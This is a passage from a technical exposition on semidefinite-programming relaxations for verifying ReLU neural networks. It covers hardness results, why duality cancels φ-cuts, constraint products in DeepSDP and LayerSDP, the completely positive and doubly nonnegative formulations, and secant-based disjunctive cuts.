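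This result also applies to cuts. Suppose the objective is g(x) − t², where g is convex and t = φᵀx. Minimising it is the same as minimising g(x) − T subject to T ≤ t², because the new objective is smallest when T = t². The new objective is convex, and the only non-convex constraint has the form of a φ-cut. Adding one φ-cut to a convex problem can therefore make it NP-hard.

The same holds for verification. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with one input, if the number of layers is unlimited. The proof allows every real number as input, but a large enough interval gives the same answer. Since a single non-convex cut makes the SDP exact for a one-input network, solving the SDP with even one such cut is NP-hard. The input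 varies only along a line, but each layer can fold that line again, so the number of linear pieces in the margin can grow exponentially with depth.

A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons has at most on the order of n^(hd) linear regions. A verifier can enumerate the regions and solve a linear program in each, which takes polynomial time if d and h are fixed. Froese and colleagues showed that no method can do much better under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n must still grow in proportion to d. Enumeration is therefore far too slow for an image classifier with hundreds of inputs.

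*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that these worst-case results do not depend on finely tuned weights, because exact verification remains hard after random noise is added to every weight and bias. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer. The network's largest output is at least m/60 above the safety threshold if the formula is satisfiable, and at least m/60 below it if no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of the clauses. Noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier can have polynomial expected running time on the noisy versions of every network. The theorem concerns networks that an adversary chose before the noise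 was added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### The cost of an approximate answer

A verifier needs only a bound good enough to show that the margin is positive, not the exact minimum. But Froese and colleagues also proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A method with such a guarantee would have to distinguish a maximum of zero from a small positive one, which is already NP-hard.

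A weaker guarantee is possible for quadratic programs with few concave directions. Vavasis (1992), in *Approximation algorithms for indefinite quadratic programming*, measures the error against the range of the objective, so that an ε-approximate solution lies above the minimum by at most ε times the difference between the maximum and the minimum. If n is the number of variables and t the number of negative eigenvalues, the algorithm works as follows:

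1. Change coordinates so that the objective separates into t concave terms, each in its own variable, and a convex remainder.
2. Enclose the possible values of the t concave variables in a box, and divide each side into m equal parts. This gives mᵗ small cubes.
3. On each cube, replace the concave terms with the linear function that agrees with them at the corners.
4. Solve the resulting convex problem for each cube and keep the best point.

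A concave function never lies below its chord, so the replacement in step 3 never raises the objective. The lowest of the mᵗ minima is therefore also a valid lower bound.

Vavasis proved that m = (n + 1)√(nt/ε), rounded up, is enough. With 100 variables and ε = 0.01, one concave direction requires 10,100 convex problems, two require about 204 million and three about 5.4 trillion. Vavasis suggests starting with a coarse grid and subdividing only where the bounds are too weak. This would often reduce the number of convex problems, but in the worst case the number is still exponential in t.

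The change of coordinates in this algorithm generally involves irrational numbers, which a computer with finite memory cannot represent exactly. Del Pia (2026), in *Rational Jacobi Rotations and the Complexity of Approximating Mixed Integer Quadratic Programming*, replaced it with a rational change of coordinates that leaves a small, controlled error. This gave the first algorithm that provably runs in polynomial time on a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, under two conditions: the number of negative eigenvalues is fixed, and the running time may grow polynomially in 1/ε. Neither condition can be dropped unless P = NP. A polynomial-time algorithm that allowed any number of negative eigenvalues could solve 3-SAT, and one whose running time was polynomial in the number of digits of ε could solve Pardalos and Vavasis's problem exactly.

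Cuts on an SDP lead to the same kind of growth. Some non-convex constraints split exactly into two convex cases, as a ReLU does into z = 0 and z = y. Park and Boyd describe a class of quadratic constraints with this property, and k of them require solving 2ᵏ convex problems. The φ-cut T ≤ t² is worse because no finite number of convex pieces covers its feasible set. The midpoint of any two distinct points on the parabola T = t² lies above the parabola, where the cut does not hold, so each convex piece can contain at most one point of the parabola.

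Ma and Sojoudi therefore approximate the parabola by chords. If t lies between a and b, the cut implies the linear inequality T ≤ (a + b)t − ab. Dividing the range of t into Q intervals gives Q convex problems, and the lowest of their minima is a valid bound. With k directions, the verifier may have to consider all Qᵏ combinations of intervals. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so splitting each pixel's range in two gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cases, or about 10²³⁶.

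Greater accuracy multiplies the number of cases further. The chord lies above the parabola by at most a quarter of the squared width of the interval. Halving this error takes √2 times as many intervals in each of the k directions, and so 2^(k/2) times as many cases.

### A local solution lies above the minimum

A local solver avoids this search by moving from a starting point to better points nearby until it finds no further improvement. It is often fast, but the value at the feasible point it returns is only an upper bound on the minimum, and verification needs a lower bound.

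An unsafe version of the running example shows how this can go wrong. If the constant in the margin is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the margin is

0.4 − z1 + 2·z2,

and its minimum is −0.1, at x = 1/2. The SDP bound is −0.35, which is inconclusive, as it should be for an unsafe network. Adding the cut X(x, x) ≤ x² leaves only true computations feasible. Suppose that a local solver starts at x = −1/2. Both neurons are off there and at all nearby inputs, so the margin is 0.4 throughout the neighbourhood and the solver stops. Anyone who took 0.4 for a lower bound would declare an unsafe network safe.

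Starting the solver from many different points makes it less likely to get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global, but doesn't prove that the best result is the global minimum. Chiu and Zhang point out that even when a solver has found the global minimum of a rank-limited SDP, one generally cannot tell from the solution itself.

A local solution with a negative margin does not prove that the network is unsafe unless the cuts have made the relaxation exact. Running the network on the input values from that solution either produces a real counterexample or leaves the question open.

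Even a local minimum can be hard to find. *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (2020) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a local minimiser of a quadratic function of n variables over a polytope, or even a point within distance cⁿ of one, for any constant c. In practice, solvers instead return points that satisfy first-order conditions, which means roughly that no small step improves the objective at a rate proportional to the step's length.

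### Duality cancels the cut

The standard way to get a lower bound is to give each constraint a multiplier and minimise the resulting function without constraints. For the SDP with a φ-cut, this bound is no better than the SDP bound without the cut.

To see why, let x contain all inputs and activations, and write the SDP as minimising cᵀx + c₀ subject to X − xxᵀ ⪰ 0 and linear constraints

⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ + aᵢᵀx + αᵢ ≤ 0.

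Here ⟨A, X⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and an equation counts as two inequalities. Let M = X − xxᵀ. The cut φᵀXφ ≤ (φᵀx)² is then φᵀMφ ≤ 0. With multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 for the linear constraints, a matrix S ⪰ 0 for the semidefinite condition and μ ≥ 0 for the cut, the Lagrangian is

cᵀx + c₀ + Σ λᵢ(⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ + aᵢᵀx + αᵢ) − ⟨S, M⟩ + μφᵀMφ.

At any point that satisfies all the constraints, every added term is zero or negative. The minimum of the Lagrangian over all x and X is therefore a lower bound on the margin. The last two terms combine into −⟨S′, M⟩, where S′ = S − μφφᵀ, so S and μ affect the bound only through S′. The rest of the argument takes three steps:

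1. X appears only linearly, so the minimum is −∞ unless its coefficients cancel. They cancel only if S′ = Σ λᵢAᵢ.
2. The remaining function of x is xᵀS′x plus linear terms and a constant. If S′ has a negative eigenvalue, this function has no lower limit. A finite bound therefore requires S′ ⪰ 0.
3. S′ is then itself an allowed multiplier for the semidefinite condition. Using S′ in place of S and setting μ = 0 gives exactly the same bound.

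Any bound that can be proved from the dual with the cut can also be proved without it. The same argument covers any number of cuts, since one can subtract all their terms from S at once. In the running example, the cut X(x, x) ≤ x² raises the minimum to 0.1, but the dual bound stays at −0.15.

The cut has no effect because it does not constrain x. Substituting X = xxᵀ turns it into (φᵀx)² ≤ (φᵀx)², which always holds. By contrast, each product constraint, such as z1(z2 − x + 1/2) ≥ 0, adds a new matrix Aᵢ to the dual and can improve the bound.

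Park and Boyd describe the general relationship behind this result. For a problem with a quadratic objective and quadratic constraints, the Lagrangian dual and the semidefinite relaxation are duals of each other, and under mild conditions they have the same value. So even the exact verification problem, written with quadratic constraints, has a dual bound no better than the SDP's.

Limiting the rank of P has the same problem. Chiu and Zhang observed that all the rank-limited versions of the SDP, from the exact problem at rank one to the ordinary SDP, share one convex dual. Once all the linear constraints have multipliers, the inner problem is to minimise ⟨C, P⟩ plus a constant over positive semidefinite matrices P of rank at most r. If C ⪰ 0, the minimum of ⟨C, P⟩ is zero. Otherwise some vector v has vᵀCv < 0, and large multiples of vvᵀ make the objective arbitrarily low. Every rank limit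 allows these multiples because they have rank one, so the dual is the same for all of them. (Chiu and Zhang also limit the trace of P, which keeps the bound finite for any choice of multipliers.) A rank limit can reduce the computation needed to solve the SDP, but it cannot raise the bound obtained from the multipliers.

To keep the benefit of the cut, one can give a multiplier only to the cut and leave the semidefinite condition as a constraint of the inner problem. This problem is to minimise

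margin + μ(φᵀXφ − (φᵀx)²)

over the feasible set of the SDP. The added term is zero at every true computation and never negative elsewhere in that set. The global minimum is therefore a valid lower bound for every μ ≥ 0 and is at least as high as the SDP bound. In the running example, with φ in the direction of x, the bound is −0.15 for μ = 0, 0.0375 for μ = 1/4 and the exact 0.1 for μ = 1/2.

But the term −(φᵀx)² is concave, so the inner problem again has a concave direction, which makes it hard to minimise in general. At μ = 1/2 the example already has a range of local minima, with x between −1 and −1/2 and a value of 0.6. A local solver that stopped there would return six times the true minimum.

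Ma and Sojoudi considered this kind of penalty and rejected it, arguing that it might put the bound on the wrong side of the exact value and that it makes the problem non-convex. The bound cannot be on the wrong side if one finds the global minimum, because the penalty vanishes at the true worst case. The real obstacle is non-convexity, because there is no efficient general way to find the global minimum of a non-convex problem.

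### Convex problems can be intractable too

Making the problem convex does not by itself make it easy to solve. Minimising the margin over the convex hull of all true computations is a convex problem that gives the exact answer, but it is no easier than verification.

Besides a convex feasible set, fast convex methods need an efficient way to test whether a point belongs to the set and, if it does not, to find an inequality that the point violates. For the SDP, the test is to compute the smallest eigenvalue of P. If it is negative, its eigenvector v gives the violated inequality vᵀPv ≥ 0. The convex hull of true computations has no polynomial-time test unless P = NP, because the ellipsoid method could use one to solve the verification problem, which is NP-hard, in polynomial time.

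The completely positive formulation of Brown and colleagues, which is also convex and exact, has the same weakness, and so does its dual. A dual certificate involves a copositive matrix C, meaning that vᵀCv ≥ 0 for every vector v with nonnegative entries. Zhang and colleagues note that checking copositivity is co-NP-complete. A set of multipliers may therefore prove the exact bound even though no fast general method can confirm that it does. The corresponding check for the SDP requires vᵀCv ≥ 0 for all vectors v, which can be verified by computing one eigenvalue.

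### What a workable method needs

Since solvers have limited time, a practical method must give a valid bound even when it stops early. Convexity alone does not ensure this, because a solver stopped partway through the SDP may have found only a feasible point whose margin is well above the SDP's minimum. The multipliers can provide a valid bound, since Park and Boyd note that any feasible point of the dual gives a lower bound, whether or not it is optimal. For a method that divides the problem into cases, the overall bound is the lowest of the bounds for all the cases, including unsolved ones, which can keep the bound of the larger problem they came from.

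The user must also be able to control the amount of computation, for example by limiting the number of directions, intervals or cases. In the worst case, a limit that keeps the computation practical leaves part of the gap open. But a verifier can add cuts or split cases a few at a time and stop as soon as the bound is positive, even if part of the gap remains. In the running example, the multiplier μ = 1/4 closes only three quarters of the gap, but its bound of 0.0375 already proves that the network is safe.

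## Replacing non-convex constraints by linear ones in a larger space

A φ-cut drops out of the dual because it becomes trivially true once X = xxᵀ. A product of two different constraints on the network does not drop out in this way. It is non-convex in x, but it becomes linear when the entries of X replace the products of variables. The relaxation therefore stays convex, and the new constraint can still raise the bound obtained from the multipliers.

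### Multiplying constraints together

If every true computation satisfies two linear inequalities, a(x) ≥ 0 and b(x) ≥ 0, then it also satisfies a(x)·b(x) ≥ 0. Expanding the left side and replacing each product of two variables with the matching entry of X gives a linear inequality in x and X. Sherali and Adams developed this method, the reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT), for general non-convex problems.

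Any x that satisfies both inequalities also satisfies their product, so the product is redundant in the original problem. It may not be redundant in the lifted problem, because each entry of X is a separate variable that x only loosely constrains. For example, the input bounds x + 1 ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0 keep x between −1 and 1, but they put no upper limit on X(x, x), and P ⪰ 0 only limits it from below. Their product is 1 − x² ≥ 0, which lifts to X(x, x) ≤ 1. So the basic SDP already contains one RLT constraint for every input. Without it, the running example would have no finite bound, because the vector of x could be arbitrarily long and z1 arbitrarily large.

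Every linear expression in the variables has a vector, which is the same linear combination of the variables' vectors and e. The inequality a(x) ≥ 0 requires the vector of a to have a nonnegative component along e. The lifted product requires the vectors of a and b to have a nonnegative dot product, so the angle between them is at most 90 degrees. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) satisfy the linear inequalities because both have component 1 along e, but they violate the product constraint because their dot product is −3. The condition P ⪰ 0 excludes such pairs only if one expression is a positive multiple of the other, because their vectors then point in the same direction.

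### Two products that close the gap

The running example has two neurons, z1 = ReLU(x) and z2 = ReLU(x − 1/2), and the margin 0.6 − z1 + 2·z2. Its exact minimum is 0.1 and its SDP bound is −0.15. The products z1(z2 − x + 1/2) ≥ 0 and (z1 − x)z2 ≥ 0 lift to

X(z1, z2) − X(x, z1) + z1/2 ≥ 0 and X(z1, z2) − X(x, z2) ≥ 0.

The SDP's own ReLU constraints set X(x, z1) equal to X(z1, z1), and X(x, z2) equal to X(z2, z2) + z2/2. Substituting these and adding the two inequalities gives

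X(z1, z1) − 2X(z1, z2) + X(z2, z2) ≤ (z1 − z2)/2.

The left-hand side is the squared length of the vector for z1 − z2, so it is at least (z1 − z2)². Hence (z1 − z2)² ≤ (z1 − z2)/2, so z1 − z2 lies between 0 and 1/2. The margin equals 0.6 − (z1 − z2) + z2, so it is at least 0.6 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.1. The two products close the whole gap, and the problem is still an ordinary SDP.

The same argument yields a dual certificate that a reader can check by hand. For every true computation,

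margin − 0.1 = z2 + 2(z1 − z2 − 1/2)² + 2·z1(z2 − x + 1/2) + 2·z2(z1 − x),

because z1(z1 − x) and z2(z2 − x + 1/2) are both zero. Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the margin is never below 0.1. The coefficients are the multipliers of the constraints, and the square is the part of the proof that P ⪰ 0 supplies.

Adding the constraint from either product alone leaves the bound at −0.15, as shown earlier, because one of the two optimal solutions still satisfies it. At each of those solutions, one product equals −3/8 and the other equals 0. The sum is therefore −3/8 at both, and the derivation above used only the sum, so a single constraint on the sum is enough.

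### Coupling pairs of neurons

DeepSDP, a verifier by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, imposes this kind of sum. For two neurons with inputs yi, yj and outputs zi, zj, its pairwise constraint is

(zi − zj)² ≤ (zi − zj)(yi − yj).

It expresses the fact that a line through two points on the graph of the ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1. Expanding it and using the ReLU equations leaves

zi(zj − yj) + zj(zi − yi) ≥ 0,

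the sum of two products of the kind used above. In the running example y1 − y2 is always 1/2, so the pairwise constraint is exactly the inequality that closed the gap.

Brown and colleagues describe DeepSDP as requiring each of the two products to be nonnegative, but the pairwise constraint requires only that their sum be nonnegative, which is weaker. Suppose two neurons have their own inputs x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], and the SDP assigns the vectors (−0.2, 0.6) to x1, (0.2, 0.4) to z1, (0.3, 0.4) to x2 and (0.4, 0.2) to z2. This point satisfies all the constraints of the basic SDP. The lifted value of z1(z2 − x2) is −0.06 and that of z2(z1 − x1) is 0.12. Their sum is 0.06, so the point satisfies the pairwise constraint but violates one of the separate constraints. Imposing the constraints separately takes two per pair instead of one.

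A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so it is useful to know when the constraints on pairs are unnecessary. Azuma and colleagues looked for cases in which DeepSDP is tight without them. They give a condition for tightness for a single neuron, where there are no pairs. They then reduce the problem for a single layer to the single-neuron case when the inputs lie in a box and the weight matrix is diagonal.

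With a diagonal weight matrix, each neuron has its own input. A linear margin is then a sum of terms that each involve one neuron and its input, so its exact minimum is the sum of the terms' minima. The SDP bound is at least the sum of the single-neuron SDP bounds, because the rows and columns of P for one neuron form a feasible matrix for that neuron's own problem. If every single-neuron bound is exact, the SDP bound is exact too, and information about pairs of neurons cannot improve it.

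This case is far from a trained network, whose neurons nearly always share inputs. The same paper also states that the relaxation is tight for a single layer with an ellipsoidal input set, whatever the weights. That cannot hold in general, because an interval is a one-dimensional ellipsoid and the relaxation is not tight for the two neurons of the running example. Take z1 − z2 as the margin, whose exact minimum is 0. At x = 0 the SDP allows the vector of x to have length 1, so the vector of x − 1/2 has length √5/2, and z2 can reach (√5 − 1)/4 while z1 stays at 0. This gives a bound of about −0.309. Adding the pairwise constraint, which forces z1 − z2 ≥ 0, makes the bound exact.

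### Why some products add nothing

These examples seem to contradict Ma and Sojoudi, who concluded that adding RLT cuts to the SDP only increases computing time. Their proof covers only the squares (z − y)² ≥ 0. Multiplying the whole vector z − y by its transpose also gives a product for every pair of neurons, but they omit these products because the corresponding terms do not appear in the original quadratic problem. The relaxation still has entries for these terms, and P ⪰ 0 links them to all the other entries, so constraining them can change the bound.

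*Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022), the paper that made the most use of RLT for verification, contains a milder version of the same mistake. It states that all the constraints (zi − yi)(zj − yj) ≥ 0 are weaker than P ⪰ 0, but this is true only for i = j. For example, let z1 = ReLU(x1) and z2 = ReLU(x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The SDP can assign (0, 1) to x1, (0, −1) to x2 and the zero vector to both outputs. This satisfies the basic constraints and the triangle inequalities, but the lifted value of (z1 − x1)(z2 − x2) is −1.

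Other products are superfluous. Multiplying z ≥ 0 by z − y ≥ 0 for the same neuron gives an inequality that the ReLU equation z(z − y) = 0 already implies. Lan and colleagues also multiplied the triangle's upper edge by z ≥ 0. For a single neuron, the result follows from the ReLU equation and the activation bound z ≤ u, but for two different neurons it removes points that the other constraints allow. In all these cases, the products worth adding combine different pieces of information.

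### The triangle inequality as a product

The gains of Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, look like a separate matter, because they added only the upper edge of the triangle, which is linear in y and z. But this inequality is also a product in disguise. For an unstable neuron, z ≤ u and z − y ≤ −l, since the ReLU never raises its input by more than −l. Multiplying these two inequalities gives

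(u − z)(y − l − z) = u(y − l) − (u − l)z + z(z − y) ≥ 0.

The ReLU equation makes the last term zero, and the remaining terms give the triangle's upper edge. This edge combines the upper and lower bounds, so it contains information that no square can provide.

Adding the triangle constraints to the SDP guarantees a bound at least as high as both the basic SDP bound and the triangle bound. Without them, the SDP bound can be lower than the triangle bound. On a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, Batten and colleagues found that the basic SDP verified fewer images than the linear program at ε between 0.03 and 0.04.

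The basic SDP can be loose even for a neuron that is never active. If y lies in [−4, 0], the true output is always 0, but at y = −1 the SDP allows z = 1/2. Adding the upper edge forces z = 0, so the verifier can delete the neuron's row and column from P without changing the bound. In many practical queries, a large share of neurons are stable.

In their verifier LayerSDP, Batten and colleagues also replaced the single large matrix P with one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers. Neighbouring matrices share a layer, and the relaxation requires their entries for that layer's activations and products of activations to be equal. A theorem on partially specified matrices guarantees that one can then fill in the missing entries to get a full positive semidefinite P, so the bound is the same as with the large matrix. The argument works because every constraint involves only neighbouring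 layers. A product of neurons several layers apart would have no entry in any of the smaller matrices.

They also tested a version that needs less computation, in which neighbouring matrices have to agree on the activations but not on their products. On a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, it verified 24% of images, against 75% for LayerSDP and 21% for the linear program. Nearly all of the SDP's advantage on this network came from passing information about products from one layer to the next.

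### Products between neighbouring layers

Lan and colleagues started from LayerSDP and multiplied the interval bounds of neurons in neighbouring layers. If xi lies between li and ui, and a neuron z in the next layer lies between 0 and uz, then

z(xi − li) ≥ 0, z(ui − xi) ≥ 0 and (uz − z)(xi − li) ≥ 0

limit the entry X(xi, z) from both sides. They also derived products within a layer from the triangle inequalities.

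For two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons, the full set has 49,800 inequalities, so Lan and colleagues added them in stages. They started with the products involving the inputs xi with the largest absolute weights, because the pre-activation of z is a weighted sum of the xi and these inputs affect it most. The bound cannot fall as inequalities are added. In tests on small random networks, the first 20% of the products between layers brought most of the improvement, while later ones improved the bound less and added more running time. In experiments on image classifiers, they stopped at 20% and left out the products within a layer, since the weights can't be used to rank them. That leaves 6,000 inequalities for the two layers.

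The table gives the percentage of the first 100 MNIST test images that each method verified. The attack column gives an upper limit for the other three. MLP-Adv is the adversarially trained network with several hidden layers from Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments.

| Network | ε | Attack fails | Linear program | LayerSDP | LayerSDP with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 0.1 | 94 | 65 | 91 | 94 |
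| 5 hidden layers of 100 | 0.026 | 91 | 21 | 75 | 90 |
| 8 hidden layers of 100 | 0.026 | 86 | 18 | 35 | 70 |
| 5 hidden layers of 200 | 0.015 | 96 | 30 | 92 | not tested |
| 8 hidden layers of 200 | 0.015 | 91 | 27 | 42 | not tested |

On all three networks that Lan and colleagues tested, the products close more than two thirds of the gap between LayerSDP and the attack limit. The largest gain, from 35% to 70%, is in the deepest network, which has eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, as one would expect if looseness builds up from layer to layer. Lan and colleagues give ε as 0.015 for this network, whereas Batten and colleagues used 0.026. This is probably a slip, since Lan and colleagues reuse the earlier attack and LayerSDP results, but if the runs did use different values of ε, these figures would overstate the gain.

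Part of LayerSDP's advantage comes from better interval bounds rather than from the triangle. Its results in the table use bounds computed symbolically. With plain interval arithmetic, it verified 80% of images for MLP-Adv, no better than the 82% that Raghunathan and colleagues had reported for the basic SDP. The evidence for the products is clearer because Lan and colleagues compared both methods under the same plain interval bounds. The products raised the verified share from 60% to 82% with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, and from 22% to 56% with eight, though solving took moderately longer.

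The abstract of that paper also reports an improvement from 0% to 82% on a network of about 10,000 nodes. The 0% is the linear program's result, and the paper has no LayerSDP figure for this network. Interval arithmetic alone verified 80%, because the network had been trained to have tight interval bounds. The result shows that the method can run at this size, but little about how much the products contribute.

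These products leave the bound in the running example at −0.15, because the SDP solution in which the vector of z2 is zero satisfies all of them as well as the triangle inequalities. Lan and colleagues multiplied the lower edges z − y ≥ 0 with each other, and the upper edge with z ≥ 0 and with itself. They did not multiply the output of one neuron by the lower edge of another, which is the combination DeepSDP uses. Neither set of products contains the other, so it remains to ask what bound they would give together.

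### The exact completely positive formulation

Brown and colleagues answered this by starting from a convex problem that has no gap and then weakening it. They replaced the input and output of each ReLU with two nonnegative variables, z and w = z − y, and turned every inequality into an equation by adding a nonnegative slack variable. For the running example, one can use s = x + 1 and t = 1 − x for the input, together with z1, w1 = z1 − x, z2 and w2 = z2 − x + 1/2. (Brown and colleagues split inputs into positive and negative parts instead of shifting them, with the same effect.) The equations are

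- s + t = 2;
- z1 − w1 − s = −1;
- z2 − w2 − s = −3/2.

The formulation imposes each equation and its square, so s + t = 2 comes with the lifted form of (s + t)² = 4. It adds X(z1, w1) = 0 and X(z2, w2) = 0 for the ReLUs. It also requires P to be completely positive, meaning P is a sum of matrices ppᵀ where each vector p has only nonnegative entries.

The proof that this gives the exact minimum shows what each constraint does. Let ξ be the entry of p that corresponds to the constant 1, and name each other entry of p after its variable.

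1. The entry of P for the constant is 1, so the squares ξ² add up to 1 over all the terms.
2. The equation s + t = 2 means that ξ(s + t) adds up to 2, and its square means that (s + t)² adds up to 4. The sum of (s + t − 2ξ)² is then 4 − 8 + 4 = 0, so every term satisfies s + t = 2ξ. The other equations carry over to the separate terms in the same way.
3. The products z1·w1 add up to zero. None is negative, so each is zero, and the same holds for z2·w2.
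4. If ξ > 0, dividing the term by ξ gives numbers that satisfy all the equations of the network, and so a true computation. If ξ = 0, then s + t = 0, so s and t are zero and the rest follow.
5. The values of the variables in P are therefore averages of true computations, with the weights ξ². An average of margins cannot be below the smallest one.

As step 2 shows, linear equations need their squared partners because an equation on its own constrains only the average over the terms. Without the square of z1 − w1 − s = −1, half the terms could have a huge z1 with w1 = 0, and the other half a huge w1 with z1 = 0. At x = 0, the average equation would still hold and every product z1·w1 would be zero, but z1 would have no upper limit, even though P is completely positive.

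The squared network equations are necessary only if w is a separate variable. The basic SDP has no row for w and uses the weighted sum z − y in its place, so the equation holds for the vectors automatically. Brown and colleagues list the squared equations as missing from that SDP, but this substitution has the same effect as including them.

The optimal solution may be an average of several worst cases, so it does not always reveal an input that attains the minimum. Because the minimum itself is always exact, solving this convex problem is as hard as verification. All the difficulty lies in complete positivity, since the other constraints are linear. *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* (2020) similarly rewrites the training of a two-layer ReLU network as a convex problem over completely positive matrices. That problem is also NP-hard, although a cutting-plane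 method solves it in polynomial time if the rank of the data is fixed.

### The doubly nonnegative relaxation

A completely positive matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Matrices with these two properties are called doubly nonnegative, and both properties are easy to test. Replacing complete positivity with double nonnegativity gives an SDP that keeps all the linear and squared equations. The two conditions are equivalent for matrices up to size 4×4, but for larger ones the relaxation can have a gap. Some doubly nonnegative matrices can be decomposed only into terms with some negative entries, and then the products in step 3 can cancel.

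This relaxation already contains the product of every pair of inequalities. The squared equations force the vector of each slack variable to equal the vector of the expression it stands for, so an entry of P for two slack variables is the lifted product of the two inequalities. In the running example, X(s, t) ≥ 0 is the input constraint X(x, x) ≤ 1, while X(z1, w2) ≥ 0 and X(z2, w1) ≥ 0 are the two products that closed the gap. Brown and colleagues proved that, in general, multiplying pairs of inequalities does not tighten the relaxation further once each inequality has its slack variable and squared equation. Extra information, such as interval bounds on the hidden neurons, can still tighten it if added as new inequalities with their own slack variables.

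| Added to the basic SDP in the running example | Bound |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.15 |
| Triangle inequalities, as in LayerSDP | −0.15 |
| Triangle inequalities and the products of Lan and colleagues | −0.15 |
| z1(z2 − x + 1/2) ≥ 0 alone, or (z1 − x)z2 ≥ 0 alone | −0.15 |
| The sum of these two products, as in DeepSDP | 0.1 |
| All products, as in the doubly nonnegative relaxation | 0.1 |

Brown and colleagues tested how much each set of constraints contributes to the bound on their 100 small random networks, comparing the results with the exact minimum from a mixed-integer solver. The full doubly nonnegative relaxation was usually the tightest and often exact. Allowing negative entries in X produced the useless bounds described earlier, and dropping the squared network equations was almost as damaging, with relative errors between 63 and 40,000. Removing the linear input constraints mattered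 least and sometimes left the bound exact. In the running example, allowing negative entries in X or dropping the squared network equations leaves no finite bound, because z1 then has no upper limit.

Published verifiers did much better than these stripped-down versions because they add interval bounds, which limit the length of the vectors. LayerSDP and DeepSDP were exact on some of the networks, while the basic SDP was exact on none. Each of the three still had a median gap orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly nonnegative relaxation. The experiment shows clearly which constraints matter, but its networks were far smaller than the image classifiers in the earlier table. A relative error also looks large whenever the exact minimum is close to zero.

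LayerSDP and its successors use only selected products because using them all would make P very large. An MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons has 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons. With two variables for each input and hidden neuron, and a slack variable for each end of each input interval, P has more than 4,100 rows and about 8.6 million distinct entries, all of which must be nonnegative. These nonnegativity conditions link every pair of layers, so P does not split into small matrices for neighbouring layers. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues reduce the computational burden by solving the relaxation in low-rank form.

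### Between the relaxation and the exact problem

A sequence of relaxations fills the space between double nonnegativity and complete positivity. It is easiest to describe through the dual certificates, which for the exact formulation involve a copositive matrix C, with vᵀCv ≥ 0 for every nonnegative vector v. Replacing each entry vi by a square ui² removes the condition on v, and C is copositive exactly when the polynomial

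Σ Cij·ui²·uj²

is never negative for any real u. Testing this is hard in general, but an SDP can test whether the polynomial is a sum of squares, which is a sufficient condition.

At the lowest level, the polynomial itself must be a sum of squares. This holds exactly when C is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries, and the corresponding relaxation is the doubly nonnegative one. The hand-checkable certificate for the running example has this form: it is the sum of one square and nonnegative multiples of z2 and of two products. At level r, the polynomial times (Σ ui²)^r must be a sum of squares. Every certificate valid at one level is also valid at the next, so the bounds never fall. On the dual side, the sets of allowed matrices P shrink from level to level, and their intersection is the set of completely positive matrices.

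Each level is a convex problem with a valid bound, so a verifier could in principle move to higher levels until the bound is positive. But the SDPs grow quickly with r, and Brown and colleagues tested only the lowest level. For higher levels, they suggest replacing the semidefinite conditions with conditions based on diagonally dominant matrices, which are weaker but require much less computation. A verifier can also exploit sparsity by forming products only among variables that occur together. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Lasserre, Magron and Zhao, 2024) derives SDP relaxations in this way for binary networks, which earlier verifiers had mostly handled with logical search or mixed-integer programming.

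## Cutting the range into pieces and adding disjunctive cuts

The products of constraints in the previous section tighten the SDP without any φ-cut. Ma and Sojoudi use the φ-cut, the non-convex condition that restores the missing half of X = xxᵀ in one direction. They divide its range into short pieces, replace the φ-cut with a straight line on each piece, and combine the pieces into linear cuts, which a convex solver can handle. They adapted the method from Saxena and colleagues, who developed it for general quadratic problems. The method builds on disjunctive programming, or optimisation over unions of polyhedra (sets that finitely many linear inequalities describe). Balas developed this theory in a 1974 technical report, which a journal published 24 years later.

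### The secant on each piece

As described earlier, if t = φᵀx lies between a and b, the φ-cut T ≤ t², with T = φᵀXφ, implies the linear inequality

T ≤ (a + b)t − ab.

The right-hand side is the secant, the line that meets the parabola t² at t = a and t = b. It exceeds t² by (t − a)(b − t), so the secant inequality is as strong as the φ-cut at the ends of the interval and weakest in the middle.

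We can divide the whole range of t into Q pieces. Every true computation satisfies the secant inequality of the piece that contains its value of t, so at least one of the Q inequalities always holds. Such a statement is called a disjunction. Ma and Sojoudi find the ends of the whole range by solving two auxiliary SDPs, which minimise and maximise t over the feasible set of the relaxation.

The secant inequality also keeps t inside its piece, because combining it with the SDP's condition t² ≤ T gives (t − a)(b − t) ≥ 0. Saxena and colleagues nevertheless list the bounds a ≤ t ≤ b explicitly. They generate cuts with a linear program, which does not contain t² ≤ T.

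With a single piece, the secant is an ordinary linear cut, and for an input it adds nothing. In the running example, the secant for x on [−1, 1] is X(x, x) ≤ 1, which is already in the SDP. On a smaller piece, the secant for an input is the constraint the SDP would contain if the verifier had started with that smaller set of inputs.

### Solving the pieces separately

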